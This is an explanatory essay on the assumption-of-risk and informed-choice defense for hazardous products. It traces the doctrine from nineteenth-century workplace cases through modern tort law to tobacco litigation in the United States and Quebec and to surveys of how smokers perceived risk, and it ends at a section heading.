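# Consumer choice and assumption of risk as defenses of hazardous products

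## What does it mean to say that a consumer assumed the risk?

The informed-choice defense holds that a firm is not responsible for harm its customers knowingly and freely risked. Makers of cigarettes, alcohol, gambling products, fattening food, social media and AI chatbots have all relied on some version of it. In court it usually appears as assumption of risk, the legal doctrine that a person who knowingly and voluntarily accepts a danger cannot recover damages for the resulting harm, or recovers less. Outside court it is also a moral and political argument, and people often switch between the legal use and the others without noticing.

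The defense works only if five conditions hold:

1. The consumer knew the risk. A vague sense that smoking is bad for you is less than a rough idea of how many smokers die of it.
2. The consumer chose freely, which means that refusing was a real option, and so was stopping later.
3. The consumer was competent to choose. A twelve-year-old can know a fact about cigarettes and still be a poor judge of it.
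4. The consumer was the one who bore the risk. A drinker can accept a danger to his own liver, but he cannot accept one on behalf of the driver in the oncoming lane.
5. The firm dealt fairly with the consumer. It did not lie about the product or hide what it had found out.

The courts' list is shorter. In *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* (1999), Daynard and Gottlieb give the elements as knowledge of the risk, a voluntary choice to face it, and a willingness to accept it. Both worked for a project that supported suits against tobacco companies, but these elements are standard law. Competence and fair dealing matter indirectly, because a child may not have appreciated the danger and a buyer who heard reassuring lies may not have known of it.

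### No damages, no wrong, no interference

People draw three different conclusions from the premise that the consumer knew the risk and chose the product anyway. One is that the firm owes this consumer no damages. Another is that the firm did nothing wrong. The broadest is that the state should not ban the product, tax it or require its redesign.

A firm can behave badly and still owe no damages. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tiller v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co* (1943) quotes in a footnote an English judge's remarks from a nineteenth-century case, *Woodley v. Metropolitan District Railway*. The judge said that employers who put men to dangerous work without doing all they could to reduce the danger were morally "highly reprehensible", and thought the railway company was one of them. In law, though, a man who took the job knowing its risks had to look after himself. These views are consistent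 because whether the company wronged the man depends on what it did, while his right to damages may also depend on what he did.

A bar on damages also does not settle what the state should do. The Los Angeles Times' *Plaintiffs Should Try Sharing in the Blame*, a 1999 opinion article about smokers' suits, says that smokers are partly to blame and should admit it. But it rejects the inference that courts and legislatures should stay out, because doing nothing would neither punish nor deter manufacturers' misconduct. Even a blameless firm may face regulation. Some railroad workers will be killed on the job even when the railroad is careful, and a legislature can make the railroad pay their families without finding it at fault.

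There is still a serious case against interference when all five conditions hold, because a ban then overrides a competent adult who understood the danger, for that adult's own good. Ausness, a scholar of product liability, counts personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that may sometimes prevail over safety. But a verdict for the defendant does not establish this case, which requires a separate argument in moral philosophy about how much consent can justify.

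### The injured workers

The doctrine is based on the Latin maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means "to a willing person, no injury is done." Judges relied on it heavily in the nineteenth century, mostly against employees.

In the English case *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), a butcher's servant fell and fractured his thigh when the overloaded van carrying him and his master's goods broke down. A jury awarded him £100, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the award. Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, worried about where liability would end, since a master might also have to pay if a chambermaid put a servant in a damp bed. He added that a servant may decline any service he thinks dangerous, and is "just as likely" as the master to know the danger. Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, reads the case as a failed attempt to establish that masters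 owed their servants a duty of care at all, and traces the later rule about fellow workers to a different case, *Hutchinson v. York*.

The American version came five years later, in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*. Farwell drove trains for two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. In October 1837 another employee left a switch in the wrong position, the engine ran off the track, and a wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that a person who takes a job for pay takes on its ordinary dangers, including the carelessness of fellow workers, and that the law presumes that the wage reflects them. Shaw also argued that the rule promoted safety, because workers can watch one another, report the careless ones and quit if the employer does nothing. Farwell's lawyers replied that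 an engineer cannot watch a switchman posted far down the line. Shaw thought it too hard to decide how far apart two workers must be for the rule not to apply.

Shaw presumed, rather than found, that Farwell had bargained over the risk of a misplaced switch. The presumption had some basis, since the economic historian Fishback reports that dangerous jobs paid somewhat more. But workers had few ways to use the extra pay to insure themselves, and anyone hurt early in their working life had not had time to save.

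Two related rules also made it harder for injured workers to recover damages. Contributory negligence, which the *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* (2021) traces to the English case of *Butterfield v. Forrester* in 1809, barred any plaintiff whose own carelessness had helped cause the accident. The fellow-servant rule barred a worker from suing the employer over a co-worker's carelessness. *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* (Witt, 1998) recounts that reformers' allies came to call these two rules and assumption of risk the "unholy trinity". In the samples of fatal accidents that Fishback describes, about half the families received any payment, and those families got about a year's income on average.

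Workers' compensation laws replaced this system for most employees. Employers paid for medical treatment and up to roughly two-thirds of lost wages regardless of fault, so a worker's supposed consent to the risk no longer prevented compensation. New York passed the first modern American statute in 1910, and by Witt's count thirty-nine other states had followed by the end of the decade. Mississippi was the last state to pass one, in 1948.

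Fishback shows that employers also wanted the change, so it was not simply a moral defeat for the doctrine. They disliked unpredictable juries, feared that legislatures would strip away their defenses anyway, and passed much of the cost on to non-union workers through lower wages. Historians also disagree about the old rules. A long-standing view treats them as a subsidy from judges to young industries. Witt finds that view incomplete because skilled workers of the time controlled much of how they worked, so it was more plausible to call them responsible than it later became.

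The moral objection is clearest on the railroads, which stayed under a negligence system. Congress abolished assumption of risk there in 1939. The Senate committee behind the change pointed out that employers, not workers, controlled how safe the work was, and that workers who refused dangerous tasks might lose years of seniority or end up on relief. Justice Felix Frankfurter, concurring in *Tiller*, called the idea that employees had agreed to bear the employer's negligence "a pure fiction". Under the five conditions, the workers often had the knowledge but lacked a free choice.

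### What the phrase covers in modern law

Frankfurter's second complaint was that courts used "assumption of risk" for two different situations. In some cases, the employer had been careless but escaped paying because the worker knew about the carelessness. In others, the employer had taken every reasonable precaution but the work was still dangerous, and courts used the phrase as a roundabout way of saying that nobody was at fault.

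Lawyers now mark this difference with the terms primary and secondary assumption of risk. A standard source for them is the Supreme Court of California's *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), in which Kendra Knight sued Michael Jewett for knocking her over and stepping on her hand during a casual game of touch football. The lead opinion, by three of the seven justices, defined primary assumption of risk as a finding that the defendant had no duty to protect the plaintiff from that risk. Secondary assumption of risk covers cases where the defendant breached a duty and the plaintiff knowingly went ahead anyway. A skater who falls on well-kept ice is a case of primary assumption of risk. If the rink has left a hole in the ice and the skater sees it but skates there anyway, the case is secondary.

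Both kinds are implied, since a court infers acceptance from conduct. Express assumption of risk means an actual agreement, usually a signed waiver. Such agreements have limited effect for consumer products. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Disclaimers* (2016) explains that a seller's disclaimer does not defeat a consumer's claim under the main American rule on defective products, though courts have enforced clear disclaimers between businesses of similar strength.

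Until the later twentieth century, most of this sorting hardly mattered because the plaintiff lost either way. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965) gives the traditional rule that a plaintiff who voluntarily assumes a risk arising from the defendant's negligent or reckless conduct "cannot recover for such harm". The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarize the common law. Courts often follow them but are not required to. Most states later adopted comparative fault, which reduces damages by the injured person's share of the blame. Daynard and Gottlieb counted forty-six such states by 1999.

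Suppose a woman buys a table saw, notices that its blade guard is loose because of a bad design, and uses it anyway. She loses two fingers. A jury values the harm at $1,000,000 and puts 40 percent of the fault on her. Under contributory negligence she gets nothing, because any carelessness of hers that helped cause the injury bars recovery. Under full assumption of risk she also gets nothing, because she knew about the guard and used the saw anyway, regardless of her percentage of fault. Under comparative fault she gets $600,000.

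Under "pure" comparative fault, she recovers some damages however large her share of the fault, but under "modified" systems she recovers nothing once her share passes about half. In the last column, she knew of the danger but had a good enough reason for using the saw that the jury finds her not at fault.

| Rule | 40% at fault | 60% at fault | Knew the risk, 0% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
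| Full assumption of risk | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Modified comparative fault | $600,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Under the old doctrine, a plaintiff who reasonably chose to take a risk recovers nothing. Some California courts had combined that doctrine with comparative fault, so that a plaintiff who took a risk unreasonably recovered part of her damages while one who took it reasonably recovered none. The lead opinion in *Knight* rejected that reading. In California, secondary assumption of risk is now part of the comparison of fault, and only primary assumption of risk remains a complete bar to recovery.

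Some lawyers would drop the phrase "assumption of risk". Simons's *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002) quotes the New Jersey Supreme Court's wish to see it "banished from the scene", and notes that the Institute's third Restatement proposes to handle the cases it covers under contractual waiver, no duty, no breach and contributory negligence. Practice still varies. The Illinois Courts' *Assumption of Risk*, a set of jury instructions, keeps the term, but in suits over defective products the defense only reduces the damages.

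### Defective products and good butter

A person suing over a product usually has to show that it was defective. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law school casebook, sets out the third Restatement's categories of defect. One is the manufacturing defect, where a single item is made incorrectly. The two that matter here are failure to warn and design defect. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the danger. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

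A buyer's knowledge of a danger weakens a claim for failure to warn more than a claim for defective design. Warning people about a danger they already understand achieves little, and under the common knowledge rule a seller need not warn of a danger the ordinary public already knows. But a saw with a loose guard is just as badly designed after everyone has heard about the problem. The user's knowledge may reduce the damages he or she recovers, but it does not show that the maker could not have built a better saw.

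Even so, Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, an influential text published in 1965, made the public's knowledge part of the definition of a defective product. The section made sellers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had taken all possible care, for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". Under comment i, an explanatory note, a product qualifies only if it is more dangerous than the ordinary consumer would expect, given what the community generally knows.

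The drafters gave examples of what makes a product unreasonably dangerous. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is. Good tobacco does not count as unreasonably dangerous just because smoking can damage people's health, but tobacco with something like marijuana in it may. Good butter is not unreasonably dangerous even if it deposits cholesterol in the arteries and leads to heart attacks, but butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil is.

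There is sense in this, because butter necessarily contains fat, and a rule that made dairies pay for heart disease would turn them into insurers of everyone who eats too much. But a seller has to prove much less under comment i than under assumption of risk. To prove assumption of risk, a defendant has to show that the plaintiff understood the particular danger, and Daynard and Gottlieb cite decisions requiring knowledge of the precise defect. Comment i keeps only one of the five conditions, knowledge, and the community's knowledge is enough. The comment does not mention plaintiffs who were thirteen, addicted or badly misinformed.

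Daynard and Gottlieb also doubt that the tobacco example describes a modern cigarette. Manufacturers use hundreds of additives and control the nicotine carefully, so the comparison with plain butter may never have fitted. The American Law Institute's members also seem to have reconsidered comment i. They voted down an attempt to include a counterpart in the 1998 *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which officially supersedes section 402A. States could keep the old wording, however, and Texas had already referred to comment i in a 1993 statute that effectively ended smokers' suits there.

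## How did tobacco companies use the informed-smoker defense in court?

Smokers began suing American cigarette companies under product liability law in the mid-1950s, but for about forty years none of them collected any damages, according to the encyclopedia article *Tobacco Litigation Trials*. Lawyers usually divide the suits into three waves. The first had died down by the 1970s, the second ran from 1983 into the early 1990s, and the third began in the mid-1990s, when smokers' lawyers began to obtain the companies' internal documents.

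In the first wave of lawsuits, the companies mostly denied that cigarettes had made the plaintiff ill. This denial fit poorly with assumption of risk, because arguing that a smoker accepted the danger of cancer comes close to admitting that the danger existed. The denial also required company scientists to be discreet. In August 1970 David R. Hardy, a leading defense lawyer, complained in a confidential letter about scientists who spoke of "biologically active" components of smoke and "the search for a safer cigarette". In a passage that Reason magazine quotes, Hardy warned that such remarks threatened the companies' success in court and doubted that an average juror would accept the lawyers' explanations of them.

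By the 1980s, the tobacco companies' lawyers wanted a defense that went beyond denial. *Historians' Testimony On "Common Knowledge" of the Risks of Tobacco Use* (Kyriakoudes, 2006) traces their work through the industry's litigation files. In 1984, the companies' law firms set up a Special Trial Issues Committee to prepare non-medical defenses, including what the public had known about smoking. Around the same time, lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon ran mock trials. Jurors who focused on the companies' conduct tended to favor the smoker, while those who focused on the smoker's choices tended to favor the companies. The lawyers concluded that "the well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff", in a document that Risi and Proctor quote in *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*.

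### Rose Cipollone

The mock trials were preparation for a real suit. Rose Cipollone, who began smoking in 1942 and developed lung cancer, sued three manufacturers with her husband in August 1983 and died the next year. The mock jurors had rated her and her family as by far the worst witnesses for their own side, because her relatives' pleas for her to stop smoking also showed that she had heard about the danger.

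The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) lists the family's claims, all under New Jersey law. The family alleged that the companies could have used a safer design, had failed to warn smokers, had promised in advertisements that cigarettes had no significant effect on health, had lied about the danger, and had conspired to keep research from the public. The trial judge rejected the design claims before they reached the jury.

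After a four-month trial in 1988, the jury found no fraud or conspiracy. It found that one company, Liggett, had failed to warn smokers before 1966 and had broken the promises in its advertising. But it also found that Cipollone had "voluntarily and unreasonably" encountered a known danger, and it assigned her 80 percent of the responsibility. Her estate therefore got nothing under New Jersey's modified comparative fault rule. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for his own losses from the broken promises. Daynard and Gottlieb explain that comparative fault did not apply to that claim.

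This was the first time a jury had awarded damages against a cigarette maker in a smoker's case, but the family never collected. An appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues, and the Supreme Court then considered whether federal law preempted, or overrode, the state-law claims.

Congress had required a warning on every pack since 1966. The first label said that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and a 1969 law changed the wording to "is dangerous". The law also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes. The companies argued that a damages award for a weak warning was such a requirement.

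Three justices thought the law blocked none of the claims, and two thought it blocked all of them. Justice John Paul Stevens and three others considered each claim separately, and their position decided the case. Smokers could no longer argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, or that the advertising had neutralized the warning label. But they could still sue over broken promises, deliberate lies and conspiracy, because the duty not to deceive people is not specific to smoking. The companies conceded that the law did not generally protect them from claims that they should have used a safer design.

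The companies' lawyers could use the label to show that the smoker knew the risk, and now also to block any claim by a smoker who started after 1969 that the advertising should have told her more. The Cipollone family dropped the suit a few months later. The jury had rejected the deception claims in 1988, but Stevens left such claims standing, and they turned out to matter more than that verdict suggested.

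### The common knowledge argument

The companies used common knowledge as a legal rule that excused them from warning smokers. They also used it as evidence that the particular smoker in a case must have understood the danger, since everyone did. It is weaker as evidence, because it relies on what the population knew to show what one person knew.

Courts disagreed about whether a judge could decide the informed-smoker defense without a jury. Under Ohio's product liability statute, a seller need not warn of a risk that is "a matter of common knowledge", and Daynard and Gottlieb report that federal courts there used this provision to bar smokers' claims. New Jersey's statute had almost the same wording, but in 1990 the state's supreme court refused to read it as an immunity for cigarette makers. In 1991 the Louisiana Supreme Court also left the question to a jury, in the case of a man who said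 he had been addicted since age twelve or thirteen.

Once the question went to a jury, many of the witnesses the companies chose were professional historians. Kyriakoudes read the testimony of eighteen of them in twenty-seven trials, most of it from 1997 to 2003. Some were leading scholars, but in fields such as military, southern or labor history. The lawyers generally passed over people who had published on cigarettes. Robert Sobel, who had written a history of the cigarette, was the committee's best-prepared witness in 1985, but the lawyers dropped him because some of his findings conflicted with their theories.

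The lawyers also did much of the research. They searched newspapers for warnings about smoking, collected slang such as "coffin nail", and gave the results to the historians. In 1985 they decided to remove markings showing that some documents came from a tobacco trade association. They canceled a survey of smoking in films because it might have helped plaintiffs argue that the companies had paid actors to smoke.

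The historians testified that warnings about smoking had been widespread. Stephen Ambrose said he had found 900 newspaper articles on smoking and health from across the twentieth century. Several witnesses cited a 1954 Gallup poll in which about 90 percent of people said they had heard or read that smoking may be a cause of lung cancer. But people who had heard the claim did not necessarily believe it. Gallup later called one historian's use of its polls misleading.

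The historians mainly left out the industry. None of them used the companies' internal records, and most gave advertising little weight. They explained that they were studying public awareness, which an internal memo could not have affected. This is a fair answer for secret memos, but not for advertisements or the companies' public denials, which reached the same readers as the warnings. In *Appendix for Fumo*, published by Stanford University Press, a historian whom Shook, Hardy & Bacon had hired for a lung cancer case describes following an instruction to restrict the research to "common knowledge" of the health risks and of the difficulty of quitting.

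In a later Canadian trial, two historians testifying for tobacco companies in Quebec relied on newspaper clippings gathered by students. The students were supposed to ignore advertisements but copied them anyway, and court rules put the whole collection on the public record. Callard (2016), in *The 'common knowledge' of Quebecers*, sorted 9,765 items printed in four French-language dailies between 1950 and 1989. She counted 3,521 cigarette advertisements and 2,830 items that mentioned health, 144 of which included denials or cast doubt on the danger. The papers did not average more than two health items a month each until after 1980.

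Callard works for anti-smoking organizations, and one person sorted all the items, without measuring how prominent each was. The result also depends on what counts as a warning. If stories about smoking bans, cigarette fires and advertisements for products to help people quit are added to the health stories, the two sides are nearly equal, at 37 percent of the items against 36. Both counts differ greatly from the one-sided flood of warnings that the historians described.

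### "Everyone knew" and "no one had proof"

While arguing that smokers had long known the risks, the companies also hired historians of medicine, who testified that honest scientific doubt about smoking lasted long past the 1950s. Proctor (2006), in *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, argues that the companies needed both claims, the first to blame smokers and the second to excuse their own long insistence that nobody had proved the danger. Together, the claims imply that ordinary smokers in 1955 knew of a danger that the companies' scientists did not. Proctor and Kyriakoudes have both testified for plaintiffs, but one can see the conflict between the two claims without relying on either of them.

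Court procedure allows defendants some inconsistency, so a tobacco company may argue both that cigarettes did not cause the plaintiff's cancer and that, if they did, the plaintiff knew they might. Defense witnesses also answered the charge of inconsistency directly, saying that popular belief and scientific proof have different standards. The historian Joan Hoff testified that common knowledge sometimes precedes scientific proof, citing chicken soup, which people took for colds long before any study supported it.

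The distinction between popular belief and scientific proof is valid, since people can be right about something long before anyone proves it. But chicken soup is a poor example for the companies because folk medicine is often wrong. A smoker who had heard cigarettes called coffin nails and then read that scientists had found no proof of harm had a reason to discount the warning. Smokers needed scientific evidence to know whether the saying was true, and the companies were publicly disputing that evidence.

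A better reply is that suspicion may be enough for someone to assume a risk. A man who eats a wild mushroom after his neighbor has told him that it may be poisonous has taken a risk, even if no botanist has tested the mushroom. Similarly, a smoker in 1955 could have accepted a suspected danger while scientists were still arguing about it. This removes the contradiction, but it also weakens the companies' position, because they had the same suspicion and far better means of checking it. If a rumor was enough to make the smoker responsible for continuing to smoke, it was enough to make the manufacturer responsible for investigating and warning. The judge in the Quebec case reached a similar conclusion in 2015, when he treated the common knowledge argument as an admission that the companies had also known the risks.

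Over time the companies gave up much of the "no proof" half. Milberger, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Tobacco manufacturers' defence against plaintiffs' claims of cancer causation*, analyzed the defense's statements and testimony in 34 personal injury suits, all but one of them from between 1986 and 2003. They sorted the arguments into seven groups:

- Nobody has proved that smoking causes lung cancer.
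- The plaintiff did not have lung cancer.
- The plaintiff had a type of lung cancer that smoking does not cause.
- Tobacco may cause this cancer but did not do so in this case.
- Another company's brand was to blame.
- Other risk factors reduced or removed the company's responsibility.
- The plaintiff knew the risks and freely chose to smoke and not to quit.

As the companies began to admit publicly that smoking causes disease, they used the first argument less often and the arguments about other risk factors and free will more often. Several of the researchers had testified in tobacco suits or worked with plaintiffs' lawyers. Their analysis shows what the companies argued but not which arguments persuaded jurors.

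### Carter and the internal documents

In 1996 a Florida jury heard the case of Grady Carter, who had smoked Lucky Strikes from 1947 to 1972 and had lung cancer. Carter took some of the blame on the witness stand: "I am responsible. I bought Lucky Strikes." The jurors struggled with his decision to smoke, according to Daynard and Gottlieb, but they had also seen evidence that Brown & Williamson knew nicotine was addictive and had not disclosed it. They found the cigarettes defective and awarded $750,000. An appeals court reversed the verdict because it thought Carter had sued too late. The Florida Supreme Court restored it in 2000, and the next year Carter became the first individual smoker to collect damages from a cigarette company.

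Daynard and Gottlieb compare this with *Rogers v. American Tobacco Company*, a case from the same year. The *Rogers* jury did not see the same evidence of misconduct, and it decided that the smoker had assumed the risk. Daynard and Gottlieb suggest that the evidence of fraud may have made the difference. That is plausible, but the two trials also had different plaintiffs and jurors, so comparing them cannot show it. Carter's lawyer lost another lung cancer case in Florida in May 1997, soon after Liggett had broken with the rest of the industry and made damaging admissions.

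In several of these trials, the companies made the surprising choice to waive comparative fault, so the jury could not assign the smoker a percentage of the blame. Daynard and Gottlieb think the companies hoped that jurors who felt the smoker was partly responsible would find entirely for the company, as under the old all-or-nothing rule. A company that lost had to pay in full. In 1999 a San Francisco jury awarded Patricia Henley $1.5 million in compensation and $50 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, although courts later reduced the punitive award. A month later a jury in Portland, Oregon, awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages over the death of Jesse Williams. Even so, smokers had won only about half the trials of the preceding three years.

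In *Tobacco Medicaid Litigation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Levy (1997) makes the case for the companies. Levy mainly opposes the suits that states had brought to recover their medical costs, but starts by comparing smokers to a skier who breaks a leg and sues the ski manufacturer. The skier offers statistics showing that people who ski break their legs more often than people who do not. Levy argues that the skier should lose, because the statistics do not show that anything was wrong with the skis, and because the skier knew that skiing was dangerous and chose to do it. Levy thinks smokers are in the same position, and that juries had repeatedly held them responsible for their own losses over forty years.

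Those verdicts deserve some weight because they came from ordinary people who had heard the evidence, for four months in *Cipollone*. But the record is an imperfect measure of what jurors thought about responsibility. As Levy acknowledges, the companies also won by disputing that cigarettes had caused the disease. The suits were enormously expensive for plaintiffs, and the early juries did not have the documents that emerged in the 1990s. Levy also accepts that a company should pay if plaintiffs prove fraud under ordinary rules, which puts his position much closer to the later Florida verdicts than his title suggests.

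### Ten years of immunity in California

For a decade, a 1987 California statute gave tobacco companies the protection they had been asking juries for. As the California Supreme Court explained in *Naegele v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2002), the statute barred product liability damages for certain inherently unsafe products, including tobacco, that the ordinary consumer knew to be unsafe. It closely followed comment i, the note on good tobacco and good butter in the second Restatement.

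The legislature repealed the immunity for tobacco manufacturers from January 1998 but kept it for some other products. Henley's case was the first to go to trial in California after the repeal. The repeal did not settle how the law would treat people who had smoked before, during and after the protected years. In *Myers v. Philip Morris Companies, Inc* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled that the immunity still covered the companies' conduct from 1988 to the end of 1997, but not their conduct before or after. Tobacco shares rose on the news, apparently because investors had expected worse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smokers May Sue for Fraud, Justices Rule*.

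### Engle, Schoeff and the Florida cases

The largest group of smokers' suits began in 1994 as a single class action on behalf of Florida smokers with diseases caused by smoking. A jury found that the companies had been negligent, sold defective cigarettes and conspired to conceal the risks. In 2000 it awarded the class $145 billion in punitive damages.

In *Engle v. Liggett* (2006), the Florida Supreme Court threw out that award as excessive and broke up the class, partly because questions such as comparative fault differed from one smoker to the next. The informed-smoker defense may have benefited the companies more here than in any single trial, because it helped turn one suit into thousands. Risi and Proctor put the number of potential claims at 800,000. By 2019, only about 250 had gone to trial, while others had settled.

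In return, the court made the first jury's findings on negligence, defect, concealment and conspiracy binding on the companies in the individual suits. A smoker still had to prove that addiction to cigarettes had caused the disease and that the companies' wrongs had contributed to it, but did not have to prove the wrongs again. The companies objected that this denied them due process.

Since most of the evidence about the companies was now fixed, their lawyers concentrated on the smoker. Risi and Proctor used a computer to compare 318 closing arguments from 159 of these trials, held between 2008 and 2016. Defense lawyers used "he" and "she" consistently more often, while plaintiffs' lawyers used "they" more, usually for the companies. To show that the smoker had known the risks, the defense relied more on spouses, siblings and children than on historians. Defense lawyers used the phrase "free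 choice" only 32 times, against 450 times for plaintiffs' lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers often quoted an admission in a 1980 industry document that the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

*Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) found that companies use "freedom of choice" to mean liberty when they speak to the public, but in litigation they use it to mean that smokers are solely to blame for their injuries. The general defense is hard to pin down because it shifts in the same way, between the claim that no one should interfere with consumers' choices and the claim that companies owe no damages.

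James Schoeff's case decided how much a smoker's share of the blame could reduce an award. After Schoeff died of lung cancer, his widow, Joan, sued R.J. Reynolds and admitted that he had been partly at fault. The jury put 25 percent of the fault on him, but it also found that he had relied on company statements that concealed important information. It awarded $10.5 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, although her lawyer had begged it not to go above $25 million. The trial judge reduced the compensation by Schoeff's 25 percent, to $7,875,000.

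In *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court restored the full amount of damages. Florida's comparative fault statute does not apply to an action "based upon an intentional tort", meaning a deliberate wrong such as fraud. The company argued that the suit was in substance about negligence and a defective product, so Schoeff's own fault should reduce all the damages. The court answered that Schoeff's single death resulted from both the negligence and the fraud, so nobody could divide the damages between them, and any reduction would also reduce what the company owed for the fraud.

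Reynolds had a reasonable complaint about fairness to the jury. An appeals court had thought that no juror could have guessed that the 25 percent would have no effect, and jurors who had known might have awarded less. But the ruling is easy to defend on the main point. Someone who lies about a danger should not pay less because the victim was careless enough to believe the lie. In a later federal case, which FindLaw describes, the jury found Wanette Smith 45 percent responsible for her death. Her widower still received the full $600,000 in compensation, rather than the $330,000 that a reduction would have left him.

 

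Florida's courts have since made the fraud claims harder to win. Linda Prentice sued R.J. Reynolds for the estate of John Price, a smoker. In 2022 the state supreme court held in her case that a plaintiff must prove the smoker relied on a statement that concealed the truth. A plaintiff who cannot prove this is left with claims of negligence and defective design, where the smoker's share of the blame still reduces the award. The number of cases is also shrinking, because former class members had only until January 2008 to file.

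### Quebec

Canadian courts first heard the common knowledge defense in two class actions that Quebec smokers filed in 1998 against three manufacturers. After a trial from 2012 to 2014, Justice Brian Riordan rejected the evidence of the manufacturers' historians. He found it inconsistent that they were willing to judge the effect of newspaper articles but not of the advertisements in the same newspapers. He also wrote that they had measured only media attention, which showed exposure rather than knowledge.

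Courts elsewhere have been more willing to infer that people exposed to information about the risks of smoking understood them. South Korea's Supreme Court held in 2014 that the risks were widely known, partly because newspapers had reported on them since the 1960s. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on that decision, objects that long-term smokers often start as children, who may not fully understand the dangers.

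Riordan partly accepted the idea of informed choice. He relied on Proctor, who had testified for the smokers, to find that the public should have known about the diseases by January 1980. He allowed about four years for a new smoker to become dependent, so he assigned 20 percent of the fault to sick smokers who had started in 1976 or later and kept smoking after January 1980, and none to those who had started earlier. His ruling follows the first two of the five conditions more closely than the American verdicts do, because it depends on whether people could have known about the diseases while they were still able to stop.

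An appeals court largely upheld the judgment in 2019, and the companies sought protection from their creditors. In March 2025 an Ontario judge approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion, most of it for the provinces and territories and more than C$4 billion for the Quebec smokers and their heirs. The payments follow Riordan's division, so Quebec class members with lung or throat cancer can each receive up to C$100,000 if they started smoking before 1976 and up to C$80,000 otherwise.

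## Did smokers know how dangerous smoking was?

Trial lawyers searched old newspapers and questioned smokers' relatives to try to show what the smokers had known. A more direct method is to ask smokers in surveys how dangerous they think smoking is. The economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded from such surveys that people, including smokers, think smoking is more dangerous than it really is. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Neil Weinstein argued against him in print and, in 2005, in federal court, in the U.S. government's lawsuit against the tobacco companies. Both sides accept that most Americans had heard about the danger by the 1980s, but they disagree about what else a person has to understand to know a risk.

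### Out of 100 smokers

*Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (Viscusi 1990) analyzed a 1985 national survey in which 3,119 people estimated how many of 100 cigarette smokers would get lung cancer "because they smoke". The average answer was 43, and the average among smokers was 37. The surgeon general's figure at the time was only 5 to 10, according to *Up in Smoke*, Reason's favorable review of Viscusi's later book on the subject. People who gave higher estimates were less likely to smoke, which Viscusi took as a sign that they acted on their beliefs. He calculated that if smokers accepted the scientists' figures, the smoking rate would rise by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

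Later surveys produced similar answers. The average estimate for lung cancer was 38 of 100 smokers in North Carolina in 1991, 47 in a national survey in 1997 and 48 in Massachusetts in 1998, while Viscusi now put the true figure at 6 to 13. When interviewers asked how many of 100 smokers would die from any illness caused by smoking, the averages were between 50 and 54, while Viscusi's range was 18 to 36. In the magazine Regulation (2002), he added that men thought smoking shortened life by about 10 years and women thought it was almost 15, while he put the real loss at six to eight.

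Viscusi had reason to expect high estimates, because people tend to exaggerate heavily publicized risks. Reader's Digest alone ran 71 articles on the health risks of smoking between 1950 and 1988. In the 1960s Daniel Horn, who directed a federal agency that spread information about smoking, remarked that shouting from a rooftop that smoking was dangerous would tell people nothing new. Viscusi argues that people smoked anyway because they have different tastes. In a study of workers in Oregon, he found that smokers accepted dangerous jobs for much less extra pay than non-smokers did.

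These findings are the best evidence for the informed-choice defense. A woman who smokes despite believing that 37 in 100 smokers get lung cancer seems to have accepted a larger risk than she actually faces.

But the surveys began in 1985, so they cannot show what Rose Cipollone believed when she started smoking in 1942. Viscusi's range for total deaths, which implies that roughly two-thirds or more of smokers do not die from smoking, is also open to dispute. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a 2020 review of the medical evidence, quotes the same claim from The Economist as an example of how people misunderstand the danger. If the true share of smokers who die from smoking is closer to half, the public's answer was about right.

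### The industry's part in the surveys

The tobacco industry paid for much of this evidence. Philip Morris USA's *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*, his testimony for the companies in the federal suit, describes the funding. Several law firms had commissioned the 1985 survey "in anticipation of litigation". Viscusi came across it around 1986 or 1987, after a lawyer at Jones Day asked him for advice on hazard warnings. The industry paid him to check the results, then let him use the data in his own research without pay or conditions. It also paid for the 1997 and 1998 surveys, the latter for its defense against a suit by Massachusetts. Viscusi ran the 1991 survey without industry support.

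By 2005 he had testified for these companies in about eight trials and given depositions in around 25 tobacco cases. He had earned just under $85,000 for his work on the federal suit, not counting the last few weeks of preparation. He said that the industry had never funded his books or articles, and that at least two-thirds of his work as an expert witness had nothing to do with tobacco.

The funding is a reason to check the numbers, but other researchers have found similar ones. In a 1999 survey of people aged 14 to 22, the average estimate of a smoker's risk of lung cancer was about 56 in 100. Weinstein agreed in court that whenever he had seen the question asked this way, the average answer was between about 40 and 60.

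### What an answer of 43 means

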